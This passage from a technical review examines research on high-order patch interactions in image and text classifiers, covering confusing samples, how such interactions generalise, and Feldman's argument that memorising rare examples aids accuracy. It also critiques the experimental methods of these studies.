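Here P(k) and Q(k) are the total sizes of the positive and negative interactions of set order k, respectively. Suppose an image has only positive interactions, with totals of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 at orders 1, 2 and 3. They raise the log-odds by 5, and their average order is (3 + 3 + 1.5)/5 = 1.5. A second image has the same interactions plus effects of 2.5 and −2.5 at order 5. The log-odds still rise by 5, but the average order is (7.5 + 25)/10 = 3.25.

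The study defines a confusing sample as an image whose interactions have a high average order, but it sets no fixed cut-off. The formula for average order does not account for whether the interactions' effects cancel out, because Zhang, Cheng and colleagues rarely found high-order interactions whose effects did not cancel.

Erratic outputs can also produce a high average order. If a network gave every masked version of a ten-patch image an independent random score, the average order would be about 5.9, with only AND interactions counted and no threshold applied. A confusing sample may therefore be an image for which the network has learned complicated patterns, or one for which its output changes unpredictably when patches are masked.

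### Why confusing samples differ from hard samples

In this study, a hard sample is an image with a high average loss during training. Loss depends on the sum of the interactions, while the average order depends on their sizes, so the two measures can rank images differently. The three invented images in the table all have log-odds of −2 when fully masked.

| Image | Low-order effects | High-order effects | Final log-odds | Probability of correct label |
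|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but not confusing | +1 | none | −1 | 27% |
| Hard and confusing | none | +6 and −5 | −1 | 27% |
| Confusing but not hard | +5 | +6 and −5 | 4 | 98% |

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found all three kinds of sample. In hard samples with few interactions, the network's low confidence came from a lack of evidence rather than conflicting evidence. Some confusing samples had many cancelling interactions but also enough simple ones for the network to answer confidently. A network's confidence therefore does not reliably show whether it classifies an image through simple patterns. Most hard samples, however, were also confusing.

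But some of the hard samples were deliberately mislabelled. To make hard samples easier to find, the researchers gave three images from each of nine classes the label of the tenth, for a total of 27 mislabelled images per dataset. The overlap may therefore partly reflect the known link between wrong labels and complex interactions. It is weaker evidence about rare images with correct labels, which would require a comparison without relabelling.

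### Exchanging parts of two networks

Two networks of similar accuracy usually had different confusing samples, so Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tried to find out which part of a network determines its confusing samples. They compared pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, mostly ResNet-56 models, and treated the first nine convolutional layers, which are closest to the image, as the low layers and the remaining 47 as the high layers. They controlled the low layers by copying in parameters from other networks they had already trained.

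For each pair of networks, they plotted every test image's average order in one network against its average order in the other. Points near the diagonal are images with similar average orders in both networks.

| What the two networks shared | What differed | Their confusing samples |
|---|---|---|
| initial high layers, architecture, training data | low layers | completely different |
| low layers, initial high layers, architecture | training data (two separate sets of 1,000 images) | more alike than in the row above |
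| low layers, architecture, training data | initial high layers | similar |
| low layers, training data | architecture above the low layers (ResNet-56 or ResNet-32) | similar |

In a further experiment, pairs of networks shared their first 11, 3, 1 or 0 layers, and each network trained its upper layers on a separate set of 1,000 images. Sharing only the first layer was enough to make the two networks' confusing samples similar. This is surprising because the first layer of a standard ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 contains only 432 of the network's roughly 850,000 weights. Results were similar for pairs of small language classifiers with the same or different first transformer blocks.

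Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the randomness of the low-layer parameters determines which samples are confusing. They argue that low layers are harder to optimise than high ones, so their random starting values have lasting effects.

### Does randomness in the low layers decide?

The experiments give some support to a narrower claim, that two networks with the same low layers tend to have similar average orders on the same images. But this support comes from visual inspection of scatter plots, and the study reports no correlations for them. It also appears to use only one pair of networks per condition, so it is unclear how much the plots would vary between pairs.

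The researchers also give no measure of how consistent the average order is within one network. They sampled ten of 25 patches, and a different ten could give the same image a different average order. If two measurements of the same network scatter widely, a wide scatter between two networks is little evidence that they differ. Repeating the measurement on one network with new patches would provide a baseline.

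The word "randomness" is also a problem, because the copied layers came from trained networks and so contain what those networks had learned from data, along with traces of their random starting values. To isolate the starting values, one could normally train two networks that begin with the same random low layers but have different high layers and see the data in different orders. If the claim is correct, their confusing samples should still match even though the low layers can change during training.

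Small training sets probably exaggerate the effect of shared layers. Each set of 1,000 images is 2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training data, so the copied layers may hold more information about images than the new data provides. Two networks trained on separate halves of the full dataset might depend more on their own data. If the networks with different low layers were trained on all of CIFAR-10, the comparison between low layers and training data also mixes the effect of sharing layers with the effect of dataset size.

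Another problem is that the researchers masked patches of the features that come out of the low layers, not patches of the image. When two networks share all nine low layers, their high layers receive identical features, so masking a patch removes the same information from both. When the low layers differ, the same patch contains different features in each network. Some of the agreement could therefore come from measuring both networks at a point where they are still identical. The experiment with one shared layer is less open to this objection if the masking still came after the ninth layer, because the features there would already differ. That experiment is the group's strongest result on this question and the one most worth repeating with masked pixels.

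Two other details limit how far the results apply. The networks in these experiments were trained on attacked images, whereas those that showed complex interactions emerging during training were trained normally. The confusing samples were also identified among test images, so that networks with different training data could be compared fairly. Memorisation therefore cannot explain why those images are confusing.

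### How much difficulty different networks share

Research that does not involve interactions has found more agreement between networks than "completely different" sets would suggest. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random parameters. At a given epoch, nearly all the networks classified some images correctly and nearly all misclassified others, whereas if they had learned independently, about the same share of networks would have been right about each image. Images moved from the second group to the first as training continued. Even networks trained on separate parts of a dataset learned the images of a common test set in almost the same order. More powerful architectures first learned the images that weaker ones had learned, then learned others.

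The order depends on the model as well as the data. Hacohen and colleagues found that a classifier built from simple linear rules learned the images in a rather different order. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) found similar evidence using prediction depth, a measure of difficulty that reflects how late in a network's layers the prediction settles. Prediction depth was highly consistent across random starting parameters, and it agreed more closely between two convolutional designs than between a convolutional network and a plain layered one.

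Newer studies of specialised images also find shared errors. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) randomly reassigned each network's errors among photographs of skin lesions and counted how many images every network would then get wrong. The actual number was significantly higher. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten kinds of classifier on a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths at each pixel. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and they misclassified 1,156 of these in all five runs. Nearly all the pixels that every classifier got wrong belonged to two classes, so a few unusually difficult classes can account for much of the agreement.

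Two individual networks can disagree about many hard images even when averages over many networks would agree. Kwok and colleagues found that difficulty scores generally vary more between runs for harder images than for easy ones. Even after averaging over five runs, the 95 per cent range for an image's change in rank reached 10 to 40 per cent of the dataset, depending on the score. The scatter plots of average order compare single networks, so they may overstate how much confusing samples depend on the network. But some differences between networks are systematic, since Kwok and colleagues could reliably tell architectures apart using the scores of as few as eight images.

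The claims about confusing samples are also hard to reconcile if different networks find the same samples hard. If 70 per cent of these samples are confusing for each of two networks, at least 40 per cent must be confusing for both, so the two sets of confusing samples cannot be completely different. The contradiction disappears if the two findings concern different kinds of image. The finding that confusing samples overlap with hard ones comes from training images, including deliberately mislabelled ones, whereas the finding that they differ between networks comes from test images. A wrong label may lead any network to use complex interactions, while the complex interactions on a test image may depend more on how a particular network happened to fit its training data.

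To separate the influence of the data from that of the network, one could train about 20 networks and measure the average order of every image in each. A high average order would be due to the data if the image scored high in nearly all the networks, and to the network if it did so in only a few. Repeating each measurement with new patches would show how much of the remaining variation is noise.

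The answer probably depends on the kind of atypical image. Random labels have no common pattern for networks to learn, and networks memorise them in different orders. The 27 ImageNet networks also agreed less about an image's label as images became less like their training data, from ImageNet test photographs to random pixels. A wrong label or an unfamiliar object is atypical because of the data, but networks may differ much more in how they respond to it than in how they respond to a typical image.

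## What the interactions imply for generalisation

Complex (high-order) interactions mostly appear late in training, when a network's performance on new images is improving slowly or not at all. This timing suggests that they generalise badly but doesn't prove it, because much else in the network changes at the same time. Researchers have therefore checked whether interactions of each order recur on new images, and have trained networks to favour or avoid particular orders. Most results suggest that high-order interactions do generalise badly. But there is also good evidence that networks must memorise some unusual training images to reach their best accuracy, and complex interactions may help them do so.

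### Comparing training images with test images

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a measure of generalisation for each order of patch set. They average the effect of each set over the training images of a class, do the same for the test images, and calculate the Jaccard similarity of the two lists of averages. Cheng, Jiang and Li later used the same similarity for OOD images. A high value means that the same sets tend to push the score in the same direction on both groups of images.

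The similarity fell as set order rose. In 2024, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found the same decline when averaging over ten classes. In 2025, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found it in a VGG-13 and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a VGG-11 trained on handwritten digits, and a small language model trained on film reviews. They conclude that complex interactions generalise less well than simple ones.

Similarity would decline somewhat for larger combinations even if training and test images had exactly the same interactions. Suppose each combination has an effect of 1 on half of all images and no effect on the rest, and a researcher averages the effects separately over 50 training images and 50 test images. The two averages differ slightly by chance, and the similarity is about 0.85. If each combination instead affects only 2 per cent of images, it will typically occur in none, one or two of the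 images in each group, and the similarity drops to about 0.31. Large combinations are usually more specific than small ones and therefore rarer, so limited samples lower their similarity more. With enough images, both values would approach 1.

Noise has a similar effect. If all the interactions of one order were independent random numbers with a mean of zero, the similarity would be about 0.17, however many images were averaged. Interactions of high set order combine more scores and so contain more noise. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low similarity of high orders to inconsistent effects. If a combination raises the score on some images and lowers it on others, its average is close to zero, and much of what remains is due to chance.

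Splitting the training images into two random groups and calculating the similarity between them would give a useful baseline. The similarity between training and test images would show a failure to generalise only to the extent that it falls below this baseline.

### Comparing two networks on the same image

In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou used a test that treats each image separately. They split the Tiny ImageNet training images into two halves and trained a VGG-16 on each. They call the second half the test set, so the second network shows what a network learns directly from "test" data. For a given image, they count an interaction as generalisable if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign in both.

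Generalisable interactions made up more than 70 per cent of the total effect at set order 1, but only 32.75 per cent at order 6. The simplest interactions were highly generalisable after eight epochs, so the patterns that transfer best are among the first a network learns. Zhang, Ren and Lou also compared pairs of large language models from different developers and again found the most agreement at orders 1 and 2. They drew no strong conclusion about orders 8 to 10 in the language models, where interactions were very scarce.

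This test compares how two networks respond to the same patches of the same image, so a combination does not have to recur on other images. But the number of possible sets affects how often the networks agree by chance. Ten patches form ten sets of one and 210 sets of six. If eight of the ten single patches have a salient positive effect in the second network, a positive effect chosen at random from the first network has an 80 per cent chance of a match. If only eight of the 210 sets of six are salient, and half of these are positive, the chance is about 2 per cent. The sixth-order figure of 33 per cent may therefore be further above chance than the first-order figure of 70 per cent. This suggests that a good part of the complex interactions reflects patterns that both networks learned from different images.

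Small random differences between the networks' scores also reduce agreement more at high orders. Chance matches and noise both widen the gap between the two percentages, so the raw figures probably exaggerate how much worse complex interactions generalise.

Two networks trained on the same half would also differ, because they would start from different random parameters. Measuring that difference would show how much of the unshared effect comes from the training images. This matters because confusing samples seem to differ so much between networks.

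*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* proposes that the total strength of generalisable interactions falls steadily as order rises, while that of non-generalisable interactions peaks at middle orders. The generalisable share can still fall steadily with order. For example, suppose that generalisable interactions have total strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 at orders 1, 5 and 9, and the others have strengths of 1, 4 and 1. The generalisable share is then 91, 20 and 9 per cent, which is lowest at order 9, but most of the non-generalisable strength is at order 5.

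### Networks trained to favour or avoid high orders

Deng and colleagues measured how their order-controlling losses affect performance. The table gives the training loss and generalisation gap of their low-order, normal and high-order networks.

| | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet, AlexNet | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss: low-order | 0.093 | 0.059 | 0.188 | 0.226 |
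| Training loss: normal | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Training loss: high-order | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| Gap: low-order | 0.384 | 0.396 | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| Gap: normal | 0.580 | 0.507 | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| Gap: high-order | 0.761 | 0.614 | 2.88 | 3.35 |

The low-order networks fitted the training images less closely and had the smallest gaps. They also had the lowest test losses, so the smaller gaps came partly from better performance on new images and not only from the poorer fit. Adding the training loss to the gap gives a test loss of about 0.48 for the low-order AlexNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.58 for the normal one and 0.77 for the high-order one. The ranking is the same in the other three columns.

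A network can have a lower test loss than another without classifying more images correctly, if it is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose two networks each classify 80 of 100 test images correctly. The first gives the correct label a probability of 99.9 per cent on those 80 images and 0.1 per cent on the other 20, so its mean loss is 1.38. The second gives the correct label 90 per cent on the 80 and 5 per cent on the 20, so its mean loss is 0.68.

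Lower confidence could explain much of the advantage of the low-order networks. A training loss of 0.093 corresponds to a typical probability of 91 per cent for the correct label, while a loss of 0.004 corresponds to 99.6 per cent. Deng and colleagues report similar test accuracies for the small tabular networks, but they compare the image networks by loss. A fairer test would stop training a normal network when its training loss reaches 0.093 and compare its gap with the low-order network's.

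The comparison between normal and high-order networks is less open to this objection. On CIFAR-10, both fitted the training images equally well, but the gap was 31 per cent larger for the high-order AlexNet and 21 per cent larger for the high-order VGG-16. On Tiny ImageNet, the increases were 4 and 12 per cent. This is the best evidence in the study that the balance of orders affects generalisation. The gap may still have grown because the networks lost simple effects rather than because they gained complex ones, since the loss function for high-order networks also discourages them from using single patches in a half-visible image.

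These experiments also use context order, whereas the comparisons between training and test images, and between two networks, use set order. A pattern of only ten patches can produce strong interactions at high context orders, so the two sets of results may concern different interactions.

Deng and colleagues tested only the tabular networks for resistance to attacks. The attack changes the input in small steps, within a fixed limit, to raise the loss. The table gives the percentage of attacked examples that each network still classified correctly.

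| Network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercials, 5 layers | Commercials, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
| Normal | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to attacks comes mainly from high-order interactions, but the results for middle-order networks do not fit this well. On the census data, these networks were more than 20 percentage points less accurate under attack than normal networks. Either middle-order interactions also make networks vulnerable, or the additional losses reduce robustness in some other way.

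### Dropout and penalties on interactions

Ordinary training methods may already limit complex interactions. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 switches off about half the units at each training step. Both units of a pair therefore remain active in 25 per cent of steps, but a whole group of five does so in only 3 per cent and a whole group of ten in 0.1 per cent, which gives the network few opportunities to learn from large groups. Zhang, Li and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that dropout weakens interactions, assuming that most of the patterns behind an interaction have effects of the same sign. They also observed this weakening in AlexNet and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10.

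They then designed a penalty on the strength of interactions between units in an inner layer, with an adjustable weight. To make overfitting severe, they used only 10 per cent of the training images in CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's test accuracy was 66.2 per cent without the penalty, 70.0 per cent with a weight of 500 and 64.3 per cent with a weight of 1,000. On Tiny ImageNet, a VGG-16 improved from 33.4 to 42.8 per cent at its best weight. Gains were below one percentage point for networks that estimate gender from face photographs, where accuracy was already above 92 per cent.

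With a dropout rate of 0.5, the same AlexNet reached 67.5 per cent and the same VGG-16 reached 36.8 per cent. Dropout lowered accuracy in some of the other networks, including a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because its result is the best from several weights, while the dropout result comes from a single rate.

Limiting interactions can improve accuracy when training data is scarce, although too strong a limit prevents the network from learning enough. The experiments do not show that high-order interactions had lowered accuracy, because the penalty acts on the average over all context orders, and Zhang, Li and colleagues found that low orders accounted for most of the interaction strength in their networks.

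### Why memorising rare images can improve accuracy

If penalties on interactions make memorisation harder, they may also have a drawback. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. Many subpopulations are so rare that the training set contains only one example of each.

Suppose a subpopulation makes up about one image in n, where n is the number of training images. If the network memorises the label of its single training example, it can probably classify other images of that kind, and its error falls by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the example has almost no benefit. The network can't tell from one example which case applies. In a long-tailed distribution, subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n together make up a substantial share of the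 data, so the best policy is to memorise all the one-off examples, including those that barely help.

Feldman turns this into a lower limit on the error of any learning algorithm:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the algorithm gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[ α²(1 − α)^(n−1) ] / E[ α(1 − α)^(n−1) ]

α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. A subpopulation appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). The fraction weights each frequency by this probability, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once.

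Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. Each one-off example that an algorithm fails to fit then adds at least 0.47/n to the error, and about 17 per cent of the training examples are one-offs. Ignoring all of them would raise the error by about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points. With ten classes, lucky guesses reduce this increase to about 7 points, compared with a lowest possible error of about 15 per cent.

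The argument also covers some mislabelled examples. If an example is the only one of its kind and its label is more likely to be right than any other label, the algorithm should memorise it even though it may be wrong. But if the training set contains many similar images with the correct label, memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

### Tests of the long-tail argument

Feldman and Zhang looked for the individual benefits that the argument predicts. Besides the memorisation score, they calculated an influence score, which measures how much including an image in the training set raises the probability that the network classifies a particular test image correctly. They searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence score of at least 0.15 on the test image.

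| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test images influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. On the 888 influenced test images, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. These training images helped the network with a few similar images and had little effect on the rest. Influences above 0.4 were almost always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike but didn't come from the same series.

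Most memorised images had no detectable influence on any test image. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, and the 1,015 pairs can include at most 6 per cent of them. The review *SoK* (2023) also notes that networks are likely to memorise all rare examples but that only some of these affect any test example. This is partly because the test set is small. A subpopulation that makes up one image in 50,000 has on average only 0.2 images in a test set of 10,000, so most useful one-off examples would have no test image to influence.

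In an earlier experiment, regularisation (measures that limit overfitting) made networks fit random labels less well but barely reduced their accuracy on true ones, which seems to contradict the argument. Feldman and Zhang reply that the regularised networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, and many random ones too, so they were still memorising. The same may be true of the low-order networks of Deng and colleagues. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, and the low-order AlexNet had a mean loss of 0.093 on its CIFAR-10 training images, so it misclassified at most 13 per cent of them and could have memorised many of the rest.

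The argument also has support outside image classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first work to test it on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the experiments on images and language as support, but cautions that memorisation may lower accuracy if many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

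### Memorising parts or whole inputs

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) suggests that the benefit also depends on how a network memorises an example. The researchers trained networks to predict the sum of the labels of three small images. Most of the images were handwritten digits. The researchers added ten characters from other alphabets, gave each a label from 0 to 9, and used each in only one training example. The test examples combined two of these characters, which had never appeared together in training.

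Three of the networks processed each image separately and then combined the results. A fourth processed the three images together from the first layer, as if they were the colour channels of one picture. The researchers trained each network with strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to prevent memorisation.

| How the network combines the images | Test loss with memorisation | Test loss with strong weight decay |
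|---|---|---|
| adds one number per image | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| linear layer on separate features | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| two layers on separate features | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| processes all three together | 22.97 | 23.65 |

In the networks that processed the images separately, memorisation reduced the test loss by a factor of 5 to 16. The network that processed them together also fitted its training examples, with a training loss of 0.002, but this did not help with new combinations.

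The structure of the simplest network helps to explain the difference. It computes one number for each image and adds the numbers, so the images cannot interact. If it memorises a character's label, it can use that label whatever the other characters are. The network that processes all the images together could instead have memorised an answer for each whole group of three, which would be a set interaction of order 3 if each image counts as one variable. Zhou, Ma and Ge did not measure interactions, so this explanation is untested.

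Zhou, Ma and Ge prove a related result for linear models. If a rare feature appears once alongside common features, the model can learn the effects of the common features from other examples and attribute what is left to the rare one. The expected error on a new combination of rare features then grows only with the number of rare features and the amount of label noise. They acknowledge that memorisation can hurt when rare features are mislabelled or coincide with other features. Their experiment reuses the same drawings of the characters at test time, so it tests whether the network can recombine memorised images, not whether it can recognise new drawings.

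Feldman's argument similarly assumes that the network's answer for one member of a subpopulation is correlated with its answers for the others. If the network recognises a memorised photograph of a rare bird from a few patches that show unusual plumage, another photograph of that species may well match, but it will not if the network needs nearly every patch in place. Memorising through small combinations should therefore help generalisation more than memorising through large ones, except with near-duplicates, where even a very large combination can recur.

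Measuring interactions on memorised images would test this prediction. Cheng and colleagues chose the images for their random-label outliers at random, so most were probably ordinary pictures with wrong labels. These are a poor substitute, because Feldman's argument gives little reason to memorise them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues selected images by their loss, which does not separate useful from useless memorisation either.

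Feldman and Zhang have published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so a direct test is possible. One could measure the interactions on an image in networks trained with and without that image. The difference would show which interactions memorisation adds. If the prediction is right, these interactions should have lower set orders for training images that influence a test image than for equally memorised images that influence none.

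### How interactions can transfer poorly and still be useful

Under both measures of transfer, a useful but very rare interaction can look like a failure to generalise. Suppose that a combination of patches has the same effect on one of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 and on one of the 10,000 test images. Averaged over each set, its effect is five times as large on the test images, so the interaction taken alone has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2. If the test set happens to contain no such image, the similarity is zero.

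Comparing two networks has the same difficulty. If a subpopulation makes up one image in 50,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that the second half of the Tiny ImageNet training set contains no example of it. The second network then cannot learn the pattern, and the first network's interaction counts as non-generalisable even if it would produce the right answer on the next image of that kind. Poor transfer at high orders is therefore good evidence that complex interactions seldom help with a randomly chosen image, but weak evidence that they never help.

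Overall accuracy can hide the same effect. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, removing the influential training images lowered overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on the test images they influenced by 27 points. A network trained to avoid high-order interactions could thus keep nearly the same overall accuracy while doing much worse on rare images. Feldman and Zhang expect any method that limits memorisation to disproportionately affect under-represented subpopulations. Reporting accuracy separately for rare and common test images would show whether low-order networks do worse on the rare ones.

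A pattern is useful for classification if it is present in most new images of its class, but useful for detecting OOD images if it is absent from them. Suppose that each patch of a pattern has a 90 per cent chance of matching a new image of the right class and a 50 per cent chance of matching an OOD image, independently of the other patches.

| Patches in the pattern | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
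| Chance that a new image of the class matches | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| Chance that an OOD image matches | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.8 | 19 | 357 |

The pattern of ten patches is a poor basis for classification because it misses about two thirds of the new images. But if a network has learned ten such patterns that occur independently, at least one will match about 99 per cent of familiar images and only about 1 per cent of OOD images. Large combinations can therefore make detection easier even when each recurs on a minority of images. A combination unique to one training image would not help, because it is absent from nearly all new images, familiar or not. On this account, detection depends on the complex interactions that transfer, and the test with two networks suggests there are many.

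This could explain why suppressing high orders reduced the loss gap in one study and lowered AUROC by 15 to 27 percentage points in another. But the suppressing losses also change a network's confidence, which affects both test loss and detection. The two studies used different versions of the suppressing loss and different networks, and neither reports both results for the same network. One could train a series of networks with increasingly strong penalties on high orders and measure each one's test loss, accuracy on rare images and AUROC. If complex interactions are responsible, the trade-off should remain after rescaling the class scores so that all the networks are equally confident on ordinary test images.
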